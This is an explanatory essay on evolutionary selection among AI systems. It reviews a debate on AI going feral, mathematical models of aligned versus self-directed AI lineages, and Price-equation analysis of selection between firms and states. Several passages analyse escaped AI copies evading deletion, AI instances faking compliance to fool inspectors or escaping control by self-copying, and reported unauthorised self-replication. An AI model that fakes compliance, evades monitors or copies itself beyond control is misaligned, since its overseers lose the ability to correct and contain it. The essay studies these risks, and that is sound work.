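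This is a good reason not to assume that AI has a survival instinct. It is a weaker reason to think that AI won't evolve, because selection can happen without a lasting entity that wants something. The RNA in Spiegelman's test tube had no desires, and the resistant type still took over. An agent template can spread in the same way, even if each of its agents runs for only a minute. Drexler's argument would be seriously weakened if researchers found that such short-lived agents consistently acted to preserve the template they came from.

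### What tests can miss

In their reply, Müller and colleagues say that breeders of complex AI can judge it only by its outward behaviour, and may therefore miss rare but catastrophic failures. Boudry answers that dog breeders worked this way for thousands of years without knowing anything about genes. He and Friederich had already conceded that breeding this way carries risks. Potato breeders, for example, often ended up with poisonous varieties.

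Boudry is right that selection by outward behaviour isn't blind, but Müller and colleagues have the better argument about safety. Suppose an AI fails disastrously once in every million tasks. A developer who runs 10,000 tests has only about a 1% chance of seeing such a failure. If customers then give the AI ten million tasks a day, it will fail about ten times a day. Every copy of a model also has the same fault, whereas a fault in one dog affects only that dog and perhaps its puppies.

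Unlike early dog breeders, AI developers can inspect the internal workings of what they breed, though they only partly understand them. To test how much this helps, one team could hide rare faults in some models and another could try to find them.

### What happens if control fails

Müller and colleagues think that imperfect containment would make escaped AI harder to contain. Antibiotics kill ordinary bacteria and leave the resistant ones to multiply. In the same way, attempts to delete escaped AI systems would favour those best at avoiding deletion.

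For example, suppose that a million ordinary copies of a program have escaped, along with a hundred copies of a variant that hides better. Each week, defenders delete 99% of the ordinary copies and 50% of the evasive ones, and the survivors then multiply tenfold:

| Week | Ordinary copies | Evasive copies | Evasive share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000,000 | 100 | 0.01% |
| 1 | 100,000 | 500 | 0.5% |
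| 2 | 10,000 | 2,500 | 20% |
| 3 | 1,000 | 12,500 | 93% |
| 4 | 100 | 62,500 | 99.8% |

The total falls from about a million to 12,500 in two weeks, so the defenders seem to be winning, but then it starts to rise. Containment can work without being perfect, though. If the defenders deleted 95% of the evasive copies each week, their number would halve every week until none were left, unless a still more evasive variant appeared. Escaped programs that never vary could not become more evasive.

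Boudry accepts the comparison with antibiotics and thinks it plausible that some AI will eventually go feral, but he disagrees about how bad this would be. He expects an arms race like the one between computer viruses and antivirus software, with well-behaved AIs hunting the feral ones. He also points out that parasites rarely drive their hosts to extinction.

These precedents are less reassuring than they seem. Most computer viruses don't mutate, so defenders have had little practice against software that evolves on its own. A parasite that wipes out its hosts usually dies with them, but AI that could run its own power stations and data centres would not. Boudry mentions an exception himself, which is that humans drove several large animal species to extinction. He replies that those animals were not intelligent, whereas feral AIs would have to compete with domesticated ones. Whether that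 competition would be enough to contain feral AIs depends on whether defenders can improve faster than the escaped systems. Controlled trials with software that evolves could give some indication.

The two sides also disagree about how close such an escape is. Müller and colleagues think that methods such as the Darwin Gödel Machine are bringing AI nearer to an ecosystem scenario. Boudry correctly replies that its agents reproduce only if they do well on coding tests that people chose. The reports of AI systems copying themselves without authorisation, which Müller and colleagues cite in July, are better evidence for their side, though a feral population would need more than the ability to copy itself. Boudry's later essay doesn't discuss these reports.

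Rana and Singh suggest checking for five properties: the system can start new copies by itself, its prompts, memories or code persist, something changes them, selection acts on the variants, and the system can reach outside resources such as cloud servers. A closely supervised system could have all five, so investigators would also need to know whether people can still stop the copying. If they found a line of agents that obtained its own computing power and changed over many generations while people tried to shut it down, Boudry could no longer say that AI is fully domesticated.

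### How much caution

Müller and colleagues don't want to wait for such a discovery. They appeal to the precautionary principle in the 1992 Rio Declaration, which says that a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible damage. But they go further than the declaration. Because the possible outcomes include the collapse of human society, they say the only acceptable course is to prepare for the worst outcome that experts consider possible.

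Boudry objects that this ignores the downsides of precautions. His examples include the countries that suspended AstraZeneca's COVID vaccine because of blood clots, although he says COVID caused far more clots. But he allows that a narrower principle might apply to risks that are both catastrophic and irreversible.

They also argue about whether AI is approaching what Müller and colleagues in April called a "Wuhan moment". Boudry objected that the COVID virus came from a lineage that had evolved in the wild for a very long time, which no AI has done. Müller and colleagues replied that their point was that people knew the possible routes to a new animal-borne disease before the pandemic and could have regulated them more strictly. Boudry doubts that anyone knew all the routes. He is probably right, but regulators can make some routes safer without knowing every one.

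Boudry has the better argument on the general principle, since nobody can tell whether a measure is cost-effective without considering its drawbacks. Researchers could observe how much a particular measure reduces the risk and what people give up for it, but observation can't settle how much risk people should accept. Both sides already support a ban on releasing self-replicating AI agents. Müller and colleagues also want all reproduction of AI systems to stay under complete, centralised human control, which would seem to rule out publishing a model's weights.

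## Mathematical models of humans and AI evolving together

As long as people decide which AI systems multiply, they can breed them for helpfulness. Lo and Zhao, of MIT's Laboratory for Financial Engineering, ask what happens when people no longer decide. In the main model of their 18 November 2026 preprint, AI lineages spread according to how fast they grow, and humans can influence this only by choosing which AI systems to help. Selection can still favour AI that makes sacrifices to help humans, as Butler hoped, because helping them benefits the AI as insurance would. But this happens only under narrow conditions, some of which tend to disappear as AI spreads.

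### Insurance against shared disasters

In *Alignment by Socialization*, Brennan, Lo and Zhao (2026) explain the principle with a simpler case. In each generation, every copy of an agent must either finish a task or observe a rule of conduct. Only the copies that finish the task reproduce in 80% of generations, and only those that observe the rule reproduce in the other 20%. An individual copy is most likely to reproduce if it always finishes the task, but a lineage whose copies all do so dies out the first time the rule matters. The lineage grows fastest in the long run if 80% of its copies finish the task and 20% observe the rule, even though each copy then succeeds only 68% of the time.

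Suppose every successful copy leaves two copies. In the long run, a lineage with the 80/20 split grows by about 21% a generation, one with a 95/5 split grows by about 5%, and one with an even split doesn't grow.

These figures are based on the average logarithm of growth rather than an ordinary average, because growth multiplies from one generation to the next. If a population triples in one generation and shrinks to a tenth in the next, the average of its two growth factors is 1.55, but it ends up at 30% of its original size. Logarithms account for this because adding the logarithms of the factors corresponds to multiplying the factors. Over many generations, selection therefore favours the lineage with the highest expected logarithm of growth, which may not be the one with the highest expected number of copies.

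This result depends on the copies sharing the same risk. If each copy faced its own risk, some would succeed in every generation, and a lineage that always finished the task would outcompete the others.

### How much help selection favours

In the model of humans and AI, the shared disaster is a shock that hits every instance of a lineage at once, such as a fault in their shared weights, a loss of power or a coordinated shutdown. An instance is a fixed amount of computing power, enough to run one copy of a reference model. A generation is one cycle of training and deployment, which Lo and Zhao assume lasts between three months and a year.

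An aligned instance spends part of its resources on a service to humans, such as public health. A self-directed instance spends everything on making more copies. "Aligned" here describes only what an instance does, whatever its goals may be. Each lineage inherits a policy, which is simply the share of its instances that act in the aligned way. After a shock, instances continue only if humans restore them or the lineage restores itself, and humans try to restore the aligned ones. The symbols are:

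- *p*: the chance of a shock in any AI generation.
- *c*: the fraction of its normal output that an aligned instance gives up.
- *s*: targeting accuracy, which is the chance that humans restore an aligned instance. They restore a self-directed one with chance 1 − *s*.
- *r* = 2*s* − 1: the difference between those two chances. It is 0 if humans help at random and 1 if they never make a mistake.
- *hH* and *hA*: the copies that an instance leaves after a shock thanks to human help, and thanks to the lineage's own ability to recover.
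- *m*: the copies that a self-directed instance leaves in a normal generation.

Suppose that a lineage shifts a few more of its instances to helping humans. It makes fewer copies in normal generations, but it keeps more of its instances after a shock. If the aligned share is *f*, the lineage multiplies by *m*(1 − *fc*) in a normal generation and by (1 − *s*)*hH* + *hA* + *f* × *r* × *hH* after a shock. A further increase in *f* stops paying when the proportional gain after shocks, weighted by how often they happen, equals the weighted proportional loss in normal times:

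*p* × *r* × *hH* / [(1 − *s*)*hH* + *hA* + *f* × *r* × *hH*] = (1 − *p*)*c* / (1 − *fc*)

Solving for *f* gives the share that selection favours:

*f*\* = *p*/*c* − (1 − *p*)(1 − *s*)/*r* − (1 − *p*)(*hA*/*hH*)/*r*

The share is 0 if the result is below 0, and 1 if the result is above 1. The first term is the value of the insurance, which is high when disasters are frequent and helping takes few resources. The second is a deduction for human help that reaches self-directed instances by mistake. The third is a deduction for the lineage's own ability to recover, which makes human help less valuable.

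As an illustration, and not an estimate, let *p* = 0.02, *c* = 0.05, *s* = 0.9 and *hA*/*hH* = 0.1. A shock then comes once in 50 generations on average, or every 12 to 50 years. With *m* = 1.5 and *hH* = 1, each instance leaves this many copies on average:

| | Normal generation | After a shock |
|---|---|---|
| Aligned | 1.425 | 1.0 |
| Self-directed | 1.5 | 0.2 |

The three terms are 0.40, 0.1225 and 0.1225, so *f*\* is about 0.155. Selection favours a lineage in which roughly one instance in six helps humans. The share falls to zero when *hA*/*hH* reaches about 0.23, so selection can stop favouring help long before AI can repair itself as well as humans can. Even if AI can't repair itself at all, selection favours helping only if humans identify the right instances more than about 77.5% of the time.

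Selection would also be very slow in this example. The favoured lineage outgrows a wholly self-directed one by only about 0.2% a generation. If it starts out a hundredth as large, it would need at least about 2,275 generations on average to catch up, according to a lower bound that Lo and Zhao derive. That is more than 500 years, even with four generations a year. Selection is much faster if nobody restores self-directed instances, because a wholly self-directed lineage then disappears at the first shock.

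### Rewards in ordinary times

Besides helping AI after disasters, people pay for it and supply it with data and hardware. Let *B* be this reward as a fraction of an instance's normal output, and suppose humans target it as accurately as they target restoration. An aligned instance then receives *rB* more than a self-directed one. If *rB* is at least *c*, the extra reward fully offsets what an instance loses by helping, and selection favours a fully aligned lineage. With the numbers above, a reward of 6.25% of normal output is enough.

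Lo and Zhao compare this condition to Hamilton's rule for helping relatives, *rb* > *c*. The two formulas have the same form, but *r* measures shared ancestry in Hamilton's rule and how accurately help is returned in Lo and Zhao's condition. An AI with no kinship to humans can therefore still gain by helping them, but only if it gets something in return, so Hendrycks's worry that humans will eventually have little to offer still applies.

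If humans help aligned and self-directed instances equally, selection never favours alignment, however much AI depends on humans. A lineage that keeps people healthy enough to repair data centres helps its rivals just as much as itself, but only that lineage spends resources on it. The dependence on humans that Butler relied on is therefore not enough by itself to make selection favour alignment.

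Cowen's argument that people will reproduce the AIs that please them amounts to claiming that *B* is large and *s* is high. A large *B* is plausible, since AI already depends on what people pay for it. A high *s* is less certain. The model assumes that human choices are at least as good as a coin toss, but people who prefer flattering chatbots to candid ones may choose worse than that. In that case *r* is negative, and larger rewards put the AI that really helps at a greater disadvantage.

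### How the reason to help can disappear

AI lineages may become better at repairing themselves, and a small improvement could abruptly end their help to humans. In one version of the model, a lineage can devote part of its output to either helping humans or self-repair, and selection favours whichever gives more protection. With the same numbers but no initial self-repair, each unit of output devoted to helping humans yields 16 units of restoration. About 28% of the favoured lineage's instances help humans if a unit devoted to self-repair yields 15, but none do if it yields 17. In the second case, the lineage still gives up about 1.4% of its output for protection, but all of it goes to self-repair.

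AI may also outgrow the help humans can give. If humans can restore only a fixed amount after each shock, the help per instance shrinks as AI multiplies, while each instance's ability to recover by itself stays the same. In the example with *f*\* = 0.155, the AI population would need to grow only about 2.3-fold for the aligned share to reach zero. If AI can keep growing without humans, the share eventually stays at zero. If it can't, shocks shrink the AI population, and AI's reason to help humans may return. This dilution applies to scarce help, such as engineers' time or spare chips, but not to a software patch, which repairs a million copies as easily as one. Lo and Zhao therefore drop the dilution in a later version of the model.

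Finally, people may stop choosing carefully. Checking which AIs are helpful takes effort, but the benefits of helpful AI may reach everyone. Lo and Zhao suppose that some people check and others hand out help at random. If both groups benefit equally, the checkers grow in number more slowly because only they spend effort on checking, and they eventually disappear. If the checkers keep some of the benefit, checking can spread, but only if enough people check to begin with. With the illustrative numbers, without self-repair and with checkers who are right 90% of the time, selection does not favour any aligned AI until about 69% of people check.

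In the model, people inherit the habit of checking or not checking, and the group that grows faster wins over many human generations. This is an unusual way to treat free riding, which societies normally deal with by taxing everyone and paying inspectors. Lo and Zhao acknowledge that institutions and collective decisions could change the result.

### Enough help for humans to survive

Even if some AI remains helpful, it may not help enough. Lo and Zhao write the growth rate of the human population as

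*γ* + *Λ*[*f* × *β*₊ − (1 − *f*)*β*₋]

where *γ* is human growth without AI, *β*₊ is the benefit from a unit of aligned activity and *β*₋ is the harm from a unit of self-directed activity. *Λ* is exposure to AI, which rises with the number of AI instances per human.

If exposure can rise without limit, and AI can outgrow humans without human help, humans survive only if the aligned share exceeds *β*₋/(*β*₊ + *β*₋). If self-directed activity does half as much harm as aligned activity does good, the required share is one third, so the 15.5% in the example falls short. Selection would still keep some AI helpful for as long as humans lasted, but the human population would fall towards zero. For 15.5% to be enough, aligned activity would have to do about 5.5 times as much good as self-directed activity does harm.

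The sizes of the two populations can also affect each other. When there are more people, they can restore more AI, which makes helping people more worthwhile and so helps the human population grow further. In the same way, a decline can lead to further decline. Chance may then decide the outcome. Two of Lo and Zhao's simulations start from identical conditions. In one, five shocks in the first human generation hold AI back long enough for humans to multiply and the aligned share to reach the required level. In the other, there is only one shock, and AI grows too fast and humans dwindle towards zero. In 1,000 such simulations, humans achieved the first outcome within ten human generations 52% of the time.

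If AI cannot recover by itself, it also weakens when humans decline. In one simulation of this case, the AI population collapses, humans recover, and AI begins to grow again.

### Control and what follows it

For now, people can also restrict AI directly. Lo and Zhao represent this as a penalty, which is the fraction of its copies that an instance loses if inspectors judge it self-directed. An instance can respond by complying, which means really helping. It can also fake compliance, or escape by copying itself where inspectors have no control. In their example, complying costs 10% of growth, faking costs 15% and escaping costs 20%. Inspectors misjudge one in ten of the self-directed and compliant instances, but the fakers always pass. Growth, as a fraction of what an unrestricted self-directed instance would achieve, is then:

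| Penalty | Self-directed | Compliant | Faking | Escaping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.910 | 0.891 | 0.850 | 0.800 |
| 30% | 0.730 | 0.873 | 0.850 | 0.800 |
| 90% | 0.190 | 0.819 | 0.850 | 0.800 |

Compliance does best only when the penalty is between about 12% and 56%. A 10% penalty is too weak to make complying worthwhile. At 90%, faking does best, because compliant instances sometimes suffer a penalty that fakers avoid.

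Better inspection would widen this range. If inspectors never misjudged compliant or self-directed instances, compliance would grow at 0.9 however harsh the penalty was, and faking would never be worthwhile. But if faking takes less effort than real help, no penalty can give real help the advantage. Developers would then have to make faking harder, perhaps with tests that an AI cannot recognise as tests.

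Control also needs people who can manage without AI. In an appendix, Lo and Zhao suppose that people who keep this ability have fewer children in normal times, but are the only ones who have any when AI fails. Selection then favours a share of independent people equal to the chance of a failure in each human generation, divided by the fraction of children they give up in normal times. If they have 30% fewer children, a 10% chance of failure keeps a third of people independent, and a 3% chance keeps a tenth. Lo and Zhao also assume that the penalty people can impose shrinks in proportion to this share, so more reliable AI leads to weaker control. It's hard to believe that dependent people would have no children after a failure, but people have little reason to maintain skills they rarely need, even if the consequences are much milder.

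Once control ends, the remaining incentives determine which AIs spread. If humans then help AIs at random, aligned activity reduces an AI's reproduction by 5% per AI generation, and shocks are rare, the ratio of fully aligned to self-directed AI falls to about 8% of its earlier value in 50 AI generations, which this example assumes pass within one human generation.

When humans still reward alignment somewhat, the decline is slower and harder to notice. In three simulated cases with the same number of AI generations, the aligned share averaged at least 87% during the first human generation after control ended, but it was falling toward 48%, 20% and 38%. It typically took 12 to 45 human generations to get close to those levels, depending on the case. AI could therefore behave well for decades after people gave up control and still behave badly later. The decline happens only if some less aligned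 lineages remain or new ones arise, since selection cannot spread a policy that no lineage has.

Training can wear off in a similar way. Brennan and colleagues study an agent that learns from experience how often people reward finishing a task and how often they reward following a rule, a process they call socialisation. Suppose the agent counts these rewards, starting with one imaginary reward of each kind. After people reward only rule-following 98 times, the agent breaks the rule 1% of the time. If developers then train it in a test environment that rewards only finished tasks, ten such rewards raise that rate to 10%, and 98 raise it to 50%.

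Deeper socialisation takes proportionally more of this training to reverse, but violations become common well before the agent breaks the rule more often than it follows it. An agent that forgets old experience is even more vulnerable. A built-in prohibition can't wear off, but experience also can't correct it if it is mistaken. Brennan and colleagues also found that memory and training targets affect socialisation in small neural networks, although they don't claim this shows that the same mechanism operates in deployed language models.

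### Evolution by design

Selection among fixed policies can take thousands of generations, but agents that change their own behaviour may adapt much faster. In their companion paper on adaptation, Lo and Zhao compare how quickly populations recover after their environment changes. Under Darwinian evolution, recovery can take arbitrarily long if the best-suited individuals are rare at first. Lamarckian evolution avoids this delay, and when learning works well enough, agent-directed evolution is even faster. In the most favourable case, the benefit of trying more variants grows roughly with the logarithm of their number, so going from 10 variants to 100 helps about as much as going from 100 to 1,000. The benefit levels off on harder problems.

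Searching faster helps only if the agents evaluate their variants by the right standard. If the standard is wrong, testing more variants leads them to the wrong behaviour sooner, even as their scores improve. Selection on real results can eventually correct the error, but perhaps slowly. Agent-directed evolution could therefore spread helpful behaviour much faster than selection does in the worked example, but only if somebody can measure helpfulness.

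An AI might design a successor very unlike itself, so *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs*, by Kenneth Harris of University College London, replaces small random mutations with a branching tree of programs that design other programs. A program's fitness is the amount of computing power that humans give its descendants. Fitness can fall over time, because a program that performs well may design poor successors. In the long run, the performance of a program's whole line of descendants matters more than its own. For example, if one line triples once and then grows by 10% a generation, while another always grows by 50%, the first is larger through the third generation and the second is larger from the fourth.

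Harris proves that average fitness approaches the highest reachable level under two conditions. That level must be finite, and every program must have at least some fixed chance of producing a "locked" copy, which performs as well as the original and produces only further copies of itself. The locked copies preserve what earlier programs achieved. Higher average fitness would be good for humans if fitness tracked benefit to them, although a single disastrous program could do great harm even when the average was high. Humans in this model only hand out computing power, and AI doesn't affect the size of the human population, so the model cannot show whether the two populations would coexist.

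*A Co-Evolutionary Theory of Human–AI Coexistence* (Chakraborty, 2026) models humans and AI as one system and tracks the physical security, trust and social legitimacy of each. A single score for coexistence rises with safety, mutual benefit, reversibility and room for AI to develop, and falls with conflict. The system is sure to settle into one stable state if the forces that damp it, including governance, outweigh the mutual reinforcement between humans and AI. In the simulations, too little governance can lead to domination, and too much can suppress AI's development.

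But Chakraborty assumes that the system always moves in whatever direction raises the coexistence score fastest, so the score can never fall. The model also has no competing lineages, and no AI can spread by exploiting the goodwill that others have earned. It can help describe what a stable partnership would require, but it gives no reason to expect selection to produce one.

### What the results depend on

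The insurance argument requires copies of the same model to behave differently, so that some are aligned when a shock comes. Lo and Zhao also examine the opposite case, in which all instances of a lineage act alike in each generation. Selection then favours either full alignment or none. With the illustrative numbers it favours none, even if AI cannot repair itself. Since copies share the same weights, they may often act alike, which seriously weakens the insurance argument. The result about ordinary rewards still holds, because with those rewards full alignment does at least as well as self-direction in every generation.

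Lineages in the model reproduce asexually, so each inherits its policy from a single parent line. Real developers borrow from rivals and can retrain a whole model family at once, so a helpful behavior could spread faster than the lineage that started it, or disappear without any competition. The model also oversimplifies behavior as a choice between two actions, and it treats humans as one population that gains or loses together, although an AI can help some people by harming others.

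Humans decline in the model because it assumes that each unit of self-directed AI activity does them a fixed amount of damage, without specifying a mechanism. If self-directed AI did no harm, perhaps because it used only resources that people didn't need, humans would survive without any aligned AI. Lo and Zhao acknowledge that they did not derive these effects from an economic model of production, consumption or resources, so the results can't be used to estimate how likely extinction is. The results also cover only the number of people, not their work or their influence over institutions.

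Nobody has measured most of the quantities in the model. Lo and Zhao drew 400,000 combinations of values from ranges they chose for illustration, with no self-repair and no ordinary rewards. The aligned share exceeded the level required for human survival in only 2.4% of them. This result depends heavily on the ranges, which are guesses, so it doesn't estimate the chance of survival. Relaxing four of the ranges together raised the figure to 99.7%, and adding an ordinary reward of 20% to the original ranges raised it to 36.4%.

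The chance of a shock is especially uncertain because Lo and Zhao have no record of failures that eliminate every AI instance except those people restore. Backups may make such failures rare. Researchers could begin estimating the quantities in Lo and Zhao's model by recording how often a fault disables all copies of an AI model at once, which systems companies then restore, and how much of the repair work AI does on its own.

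## Selection at several levels, and whether humans and AI could become one unit

Lo and Zhao's model treats humans as a single population that faces competing lineages of AI. Real competition happens at several nested levels at once, as agents compete for use within a firm, firms compete for customers, and states compete for wealth and power. Multilevel selection acts on individuals and the groups they belong to at the same time, so a trait can lose at one level and win at another. For example, an agent that helps its colleagues may leave fewer copies than they do while its firm outgrows every rival.

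### The Price equation for groups

Biologists separate the levels with the Price equation, which George Price, a chemist and science journalist, derived after he turned to evolutionary theory. For a population divided into groups, it is:

change in the average trait = Cov(*W*, *Z*)/*W̄* + E(*W*Δ*z*)/*W̄*

- *Z*: the average value of the trait in a group, such as the share of its agents that are aligned.
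- *W*: the group's fitness, which is its size in the next generation divided by its size now.
- *W̄*: the average of *W* over all groups. Every average here counts a group in proportion to its present size.
- Cov(*W*, *Z*): the covariance of fitness and trait. To find it, multiply how far each group is from the average fitness by how far it is from the average trait, then average the products. It is positive if groups with more of the trait grow faster.
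- Δ*z*: the change in the trait inside a group from one generation to the next.
- E(*W*Δ*z*): the average of *W* times Δ*z*, so that changes in fast-growing groups count for more.

*The Price Equation Program* explains that the first term is the change caused by selection between groups and the second is the change caused by selection within them. This assumes that members copy themselves faithfully. If they don't, the second term also includes any changes introduced by copying.

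Suppose there are two groups of 100 agents. Aligned agents do something that benefits everyone in their group, at a cost to themselves. Each agent leaves 1 copy, plus its group's aligned share, minus 0.3 if it is aligned itself:

| | Group A | Group B | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aligned agents now | 80 of 100 | 20 of 100 | 100 of 200 (50%) |
| Copies per aligned agent | 1.5 | 0.9 | 1.38 |
| Copies per other agent | 1.8 | 1.2 | 1.32 |
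| Aligned agents next | 120 of 156 (76.9%) | 18 of 114 (15.8%) | 138 of 270 (51.1%) |

The aligned share falls in both groups but rises overall because the group with more aligned agents grows faster. Group A's fitness is 1.56 and group B's is 1.14, so the average is 1.35. Group A is 0.21 above the average fitness and 0.3 above the average aligned share, and group B is equally far below both, so the covariance is 0.21 × 0.3 = 0.063. Dividing by the average fitness gives a between-group effect of +0.0467. Within the groups, the aligned share changes by −0.0308 in A and −0.0421 in B. Multiplying each change by its group's fitness gives about −0.048 in both cases, and dividing by 1.35 gives a within-group effect of −0.0356. The two effects add up to +0.0111, which is the rise from 50% to 51.1%.

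But the rise doesn't last if the two groups stay separate and the same rule applies in every generation. The aligned share peaks at 53% in the third generation, drops below 50% by the sixth and reaches 32% by the tenth. By then about 95% of all agents belong to group A, so selection between groups has little effect, while the aligned share within group A keeps falling.

Costly help lasts only if something keeps restoring the differences between groups. *Strong segregation promotes self-destructive cooperation* describes an extreme case in which cooperators destroy themselves. They persisted only when the population was split into tiny subgroups, with a critical average size of about 1.5 members. At that size, most subgroups contained a single type. Firms that each run all their agents on one model would be similarly uniform. If all of one firm's agents were aligned and none of another's were,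 the mix within each firm would stay the same. Under the rule above, the aligned share across both firms would still rise from 50% to 63% in one generation.

In the example, the predictions come from the assumed rule about copies, and the equation only shows where the change occurred. Gardner (2020), in *Price's equation made clear*, stresses that the equation is an identity, true of any change whatever its cause. Critics have compared it to the footballer's joke that a team wins by scoring more goals than its opponents, but Gardner replies that this is exactly what someone learning the game needs to know.

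### When the trait is human work

Now let the trait be the share of roles that humans hold, and let the groups be firms. The effect of competition between firms depends on whether human work speeds up or slows down a firm's growth. In the three cases below, humans start with 80% of the roles in one firm and 20% in the other, and a role held by a human always leaves 0.3 fewer successors than one held by AI in the same firm:

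| Successors per role | Between firms | Within firms | Human share, from 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 + human share − 0.3 if human | +0.0467 | −0.0356 | 51.1% |
| 1.5 − 0.3 if human | −0.0200 | −0.0356 | 44.4% |
| 2 − human share − 0.3 if human | −0.0867 | −0.0356 | 37.8% |

The first case is the earlier example with new labels. In the last case both terms are negative, and competition between firms reduces the human share more than competition inside them does. The number of human roles still rises slightly, from 100 to 102, while AI roles rise from 100 to 168, so a falling human share does not by itself mean unemployment.

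So competition between firms protects human work only where keeping people makes a firm grow much faster. With firms divided as they are in this example, if a fully automated firm stayed the same size, a fully human one would have to grow by more than 53% per generation to stop the overall human share from falling. An advantage that large might exist where customers insist on a person or the law requires one, but not in most businesses.

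In the middle case, the first term is negative even though nothing happens at the level of the firm. Human roles multiply more slowly wherever they are, so a firm with many of them grows more slowly. Martins and Nomura (2026), in *Beyond formal equivalence*, warn that differences between individuals can contribute to the between-group term in this way, so the term doesn't establish that selection acts on groups. The distinction affects the remedy. If human roles simply produce less, better tools for the people in them would help at both levels. If waiting for one human signature delays a whole firm, as the last case might represent, the firm could keep its staff and reorganise its approvals.

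An experiment with bacteria shows that selection between groups can protect a slower-growing competitor. Rainey (2023), in *Major evolutionary transitions in individuality between humans and AI*, describes 60 small wells that each began with equal numbers of red and green cells, identical except for their fluorescent colour. Every 48 hours, the experimenters chose 30 wells and used each to start two new ones, with about 100 cells in each sample. When they chose at random, the green cells, which grew slightly faster, had taken over every well after 35 rounds. When they chose the wells closest to an even mixture, which looked yellow, both colours survived.

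The red cells survived because the experimenters selected for yellow. Slower human workers could survive in mixed firms for a similar reason, but customers, voters or regulators would have to keep choosing those firms. The experiment doesn't show that competition alone would favor them.

### Agents in firms and firms in states

A company that copies its highest-scoring agents may end up with agents that take credit for others' work or use up shared computing time. If it instead scores whole teams and copies every member of the best ones, an agent that harms its teammates lowers its own chances of being copied. *Shifting the Level of Selection in Science* makes this argument with examples from animal husbandry, team sports and professional organisations. Selecting groups favours cooperation because the members share a fate, even if nobody understands why it works.

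Cooperation inside a team can still harm those outside it. If a company scores a team of agents on sales, the agents may cooperate very well in misleading customers. To make team selection favour honesty, the company would have to count customers' losses against the team, and it has little reason to do that unless customers or courts make it pay for those losses.

Agents may also turn over much faster than firms. In the first example, ten rounds of copying reduce the aligned share of group A from 80% to 34%. If agents go through ten rounds before a firm's customers notice a difference, the firm may already have lost most of the alignment that would have won them over. This suggests scoring teams often, or preventing selection within them by giving every member the same model.

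A state can change these terms for the firms inside its borders by taxing automation, requiring a human in certain jobs, or subsidising firms that employ people. The change in the human share of all roles worldwide then has three parts: between states, between firms within a state, and between roles within a firm. If protecting human work slows the whole economy, the policy helps the human share within and between the state's firms but hurts it in competition between states.

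For example, suppose two states start with equally many roles. One keeps humans in half of its roles and grows by 2% a year. The other keeps them in a tenth and grows by 4%. After 35 years, the first state's share of all roles has fallen from 50% to 34%, and the share of roles held by humans across both states has fallen from 30% to 23%. But nobody in the first state has lost a role, and its economy has doubled.

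Whether the slower state's people should worry depends on how the faster state uses its size. If the two only trade, the slower state can keep its policy. If the faster state can conquer it or take over its industries, the slower state will eventually lose its policy because of its slow growth. The Price equation shows the same fall in the average in both cases.

### Group selection or kin selection?

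Biologists have argued about group selection for decades. Early versions held that many traits evolved for the good of the group or even the species. In the 1960s, George Williams and John Maynard Smith objected that selfish individuals would usually take over a group of altruists, unless groups were small and there was little migration between them. Kin selection became the more popular explanation for altruism.

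Gardner thinks that the Price equation largely resolves the dispute, because the two theories divide the same total in different ways. In the first example, an aligned agent belongs on average to a group that is 68% aligned, and any other agent to one that is 32% aligned. The difference, 0.36, serves as relatedness in Hamilton's rule, *rb* > *c*. The benefit *b* of being in a fully aligned group instead of a wholly unaligned one is 1, and the cost *c* is 0.3. Alignment spreads because *rb* is 0.36, which is greater than *c*. In this version the benefit contributes +0.0667 and the cost −0.0556, compared with +0.0467 and −0.0356 in the group version. Both pairs add up to +0.0111.

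According to *Kin and multilevel selection in social evolution*, most biologists accept that kin selection and multilevel selection are equivalent, although a growing number dissent. Both theories require helpers to meet other helpers more often than they would by chance. After reviewing 94 studies on the subject, Martins and Nomura conclude that two models can be mathematically equivalent and still represent different causes or be used to answer different questions.

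Kin selection and group selection make the same predictions about humans and AI when they start from the same assumptions, but their equivalence does affect Hendrycks's argument. He considers kin selection first, notes that AIs and humans are unrelated, and then considers group selection as a separate hope. Suppose an AI helps humans and they reward its whole firm by more than the help costs. Whether selection favors helping then depends on the extent to which the other agents sharing the reward are also helpers, not on the AI's relatedness to humans. If every agent in the firm is a copy of one helpful model, all of them are helpers.

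The dispute also raises the question of what to count, since some models of multilevel selection track individuals within groups and others track the groups themselves. Suppose one firm has 10,000 automated roles and 99 family businesses have ten human roles each. Humans then work in 99% of firms but hold only 9% of roles. Someone who counts only the firms that still employ people could miss most of the change.

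### When a group becomes an individual

Biologists call it a major transition in individuality when formerly independent units become parts of a new unit that reproduces and is selected as a whole. This happened when cells became parts of animals and when solitary insects became members of colonies. Maynard Smith and Szathmáry introduced the wider idea of major transitions in 1995, and Szathmáry later wrote about evolvable AI with two other colleagues. *A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life* (2024) quotes one of their 1995 criteria, that units that could replicate independently before the transition can afterwards replicate only as parts of something larger.

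Some transitions unite relatives, as when the descendants of one cell stay together and form a body, and others unite unrelated partners. *The first major transition* (2026) notes that in both kinds, selection between the parts weakens but does not disappear. In cancer, for example, a cell that keeps dividing despite signals to stop can multiply at the expense of the body.

Natural selection among groups seems to require that groups can already reproduce, which makes it hard to explain how they acquire that ability. Rainey proposes that the surroundings can supply it at first. He imagines a pond in which bacteria need oxygen from the surface and can stay at the surface only by attaching to reeds. One cell settles on each reed and its descendants form a mat. When a mat grows too heavy and sinks, a cell from another mat settles on the empty reed. Mats now differ, leave offspring and resemble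 their parents, although no cell has evolved a way to make mats reproduce. Selection among mats can then favour cells that make longer-lasting mats, and eventually the mats may no longer need the reeds.

Rainey calls this ecological scaffolding and argues that laws and customs could do the same for humans and AI. He doubts that they could do it for whole human societies because societies, unlike beehives, rarely produce offspring that resemble them. He compares one society expanding and replacing another to grey squirrels replacing red ones. Nejad Kourki (2025), in *Major transitions in sociocultural evolution*, agrees that societies rarely reproduce and makes this the main objection to describing human history as a series of major transitions. Societies mostly persist or grow. Neither process builds complex adaptations the way reproduction does, and growth alone doesn't make a society fitter,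 just as having more cells doesn't by itself make a tree fitter.

### Could a person and an AI reproduce as one?

Rainey's proposal avoids this objection because the new unit would be a person with an AI device, and people reproduce. For the pair to become one unit, the partners must reproduce together, offspring must inherit both the human part and the AI part, and pairs must differ in ways that affect how many offspring pairs they leave. Suppose the law required everyone to have such a device, and required parents to copy its contents to a new device for each child. Pairs would then have offspring pairs. They would differ because each device learns from its owner, and some would have more children than others. Rainey called transitions of this kind "imminently realizable" in 2023.

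Present use of AI falls well short of the first condition. People have children without involving AI, and developers' copying of models doesn't depend on human births. If a person dies childless, developers can still copy the model that person used just as widely.

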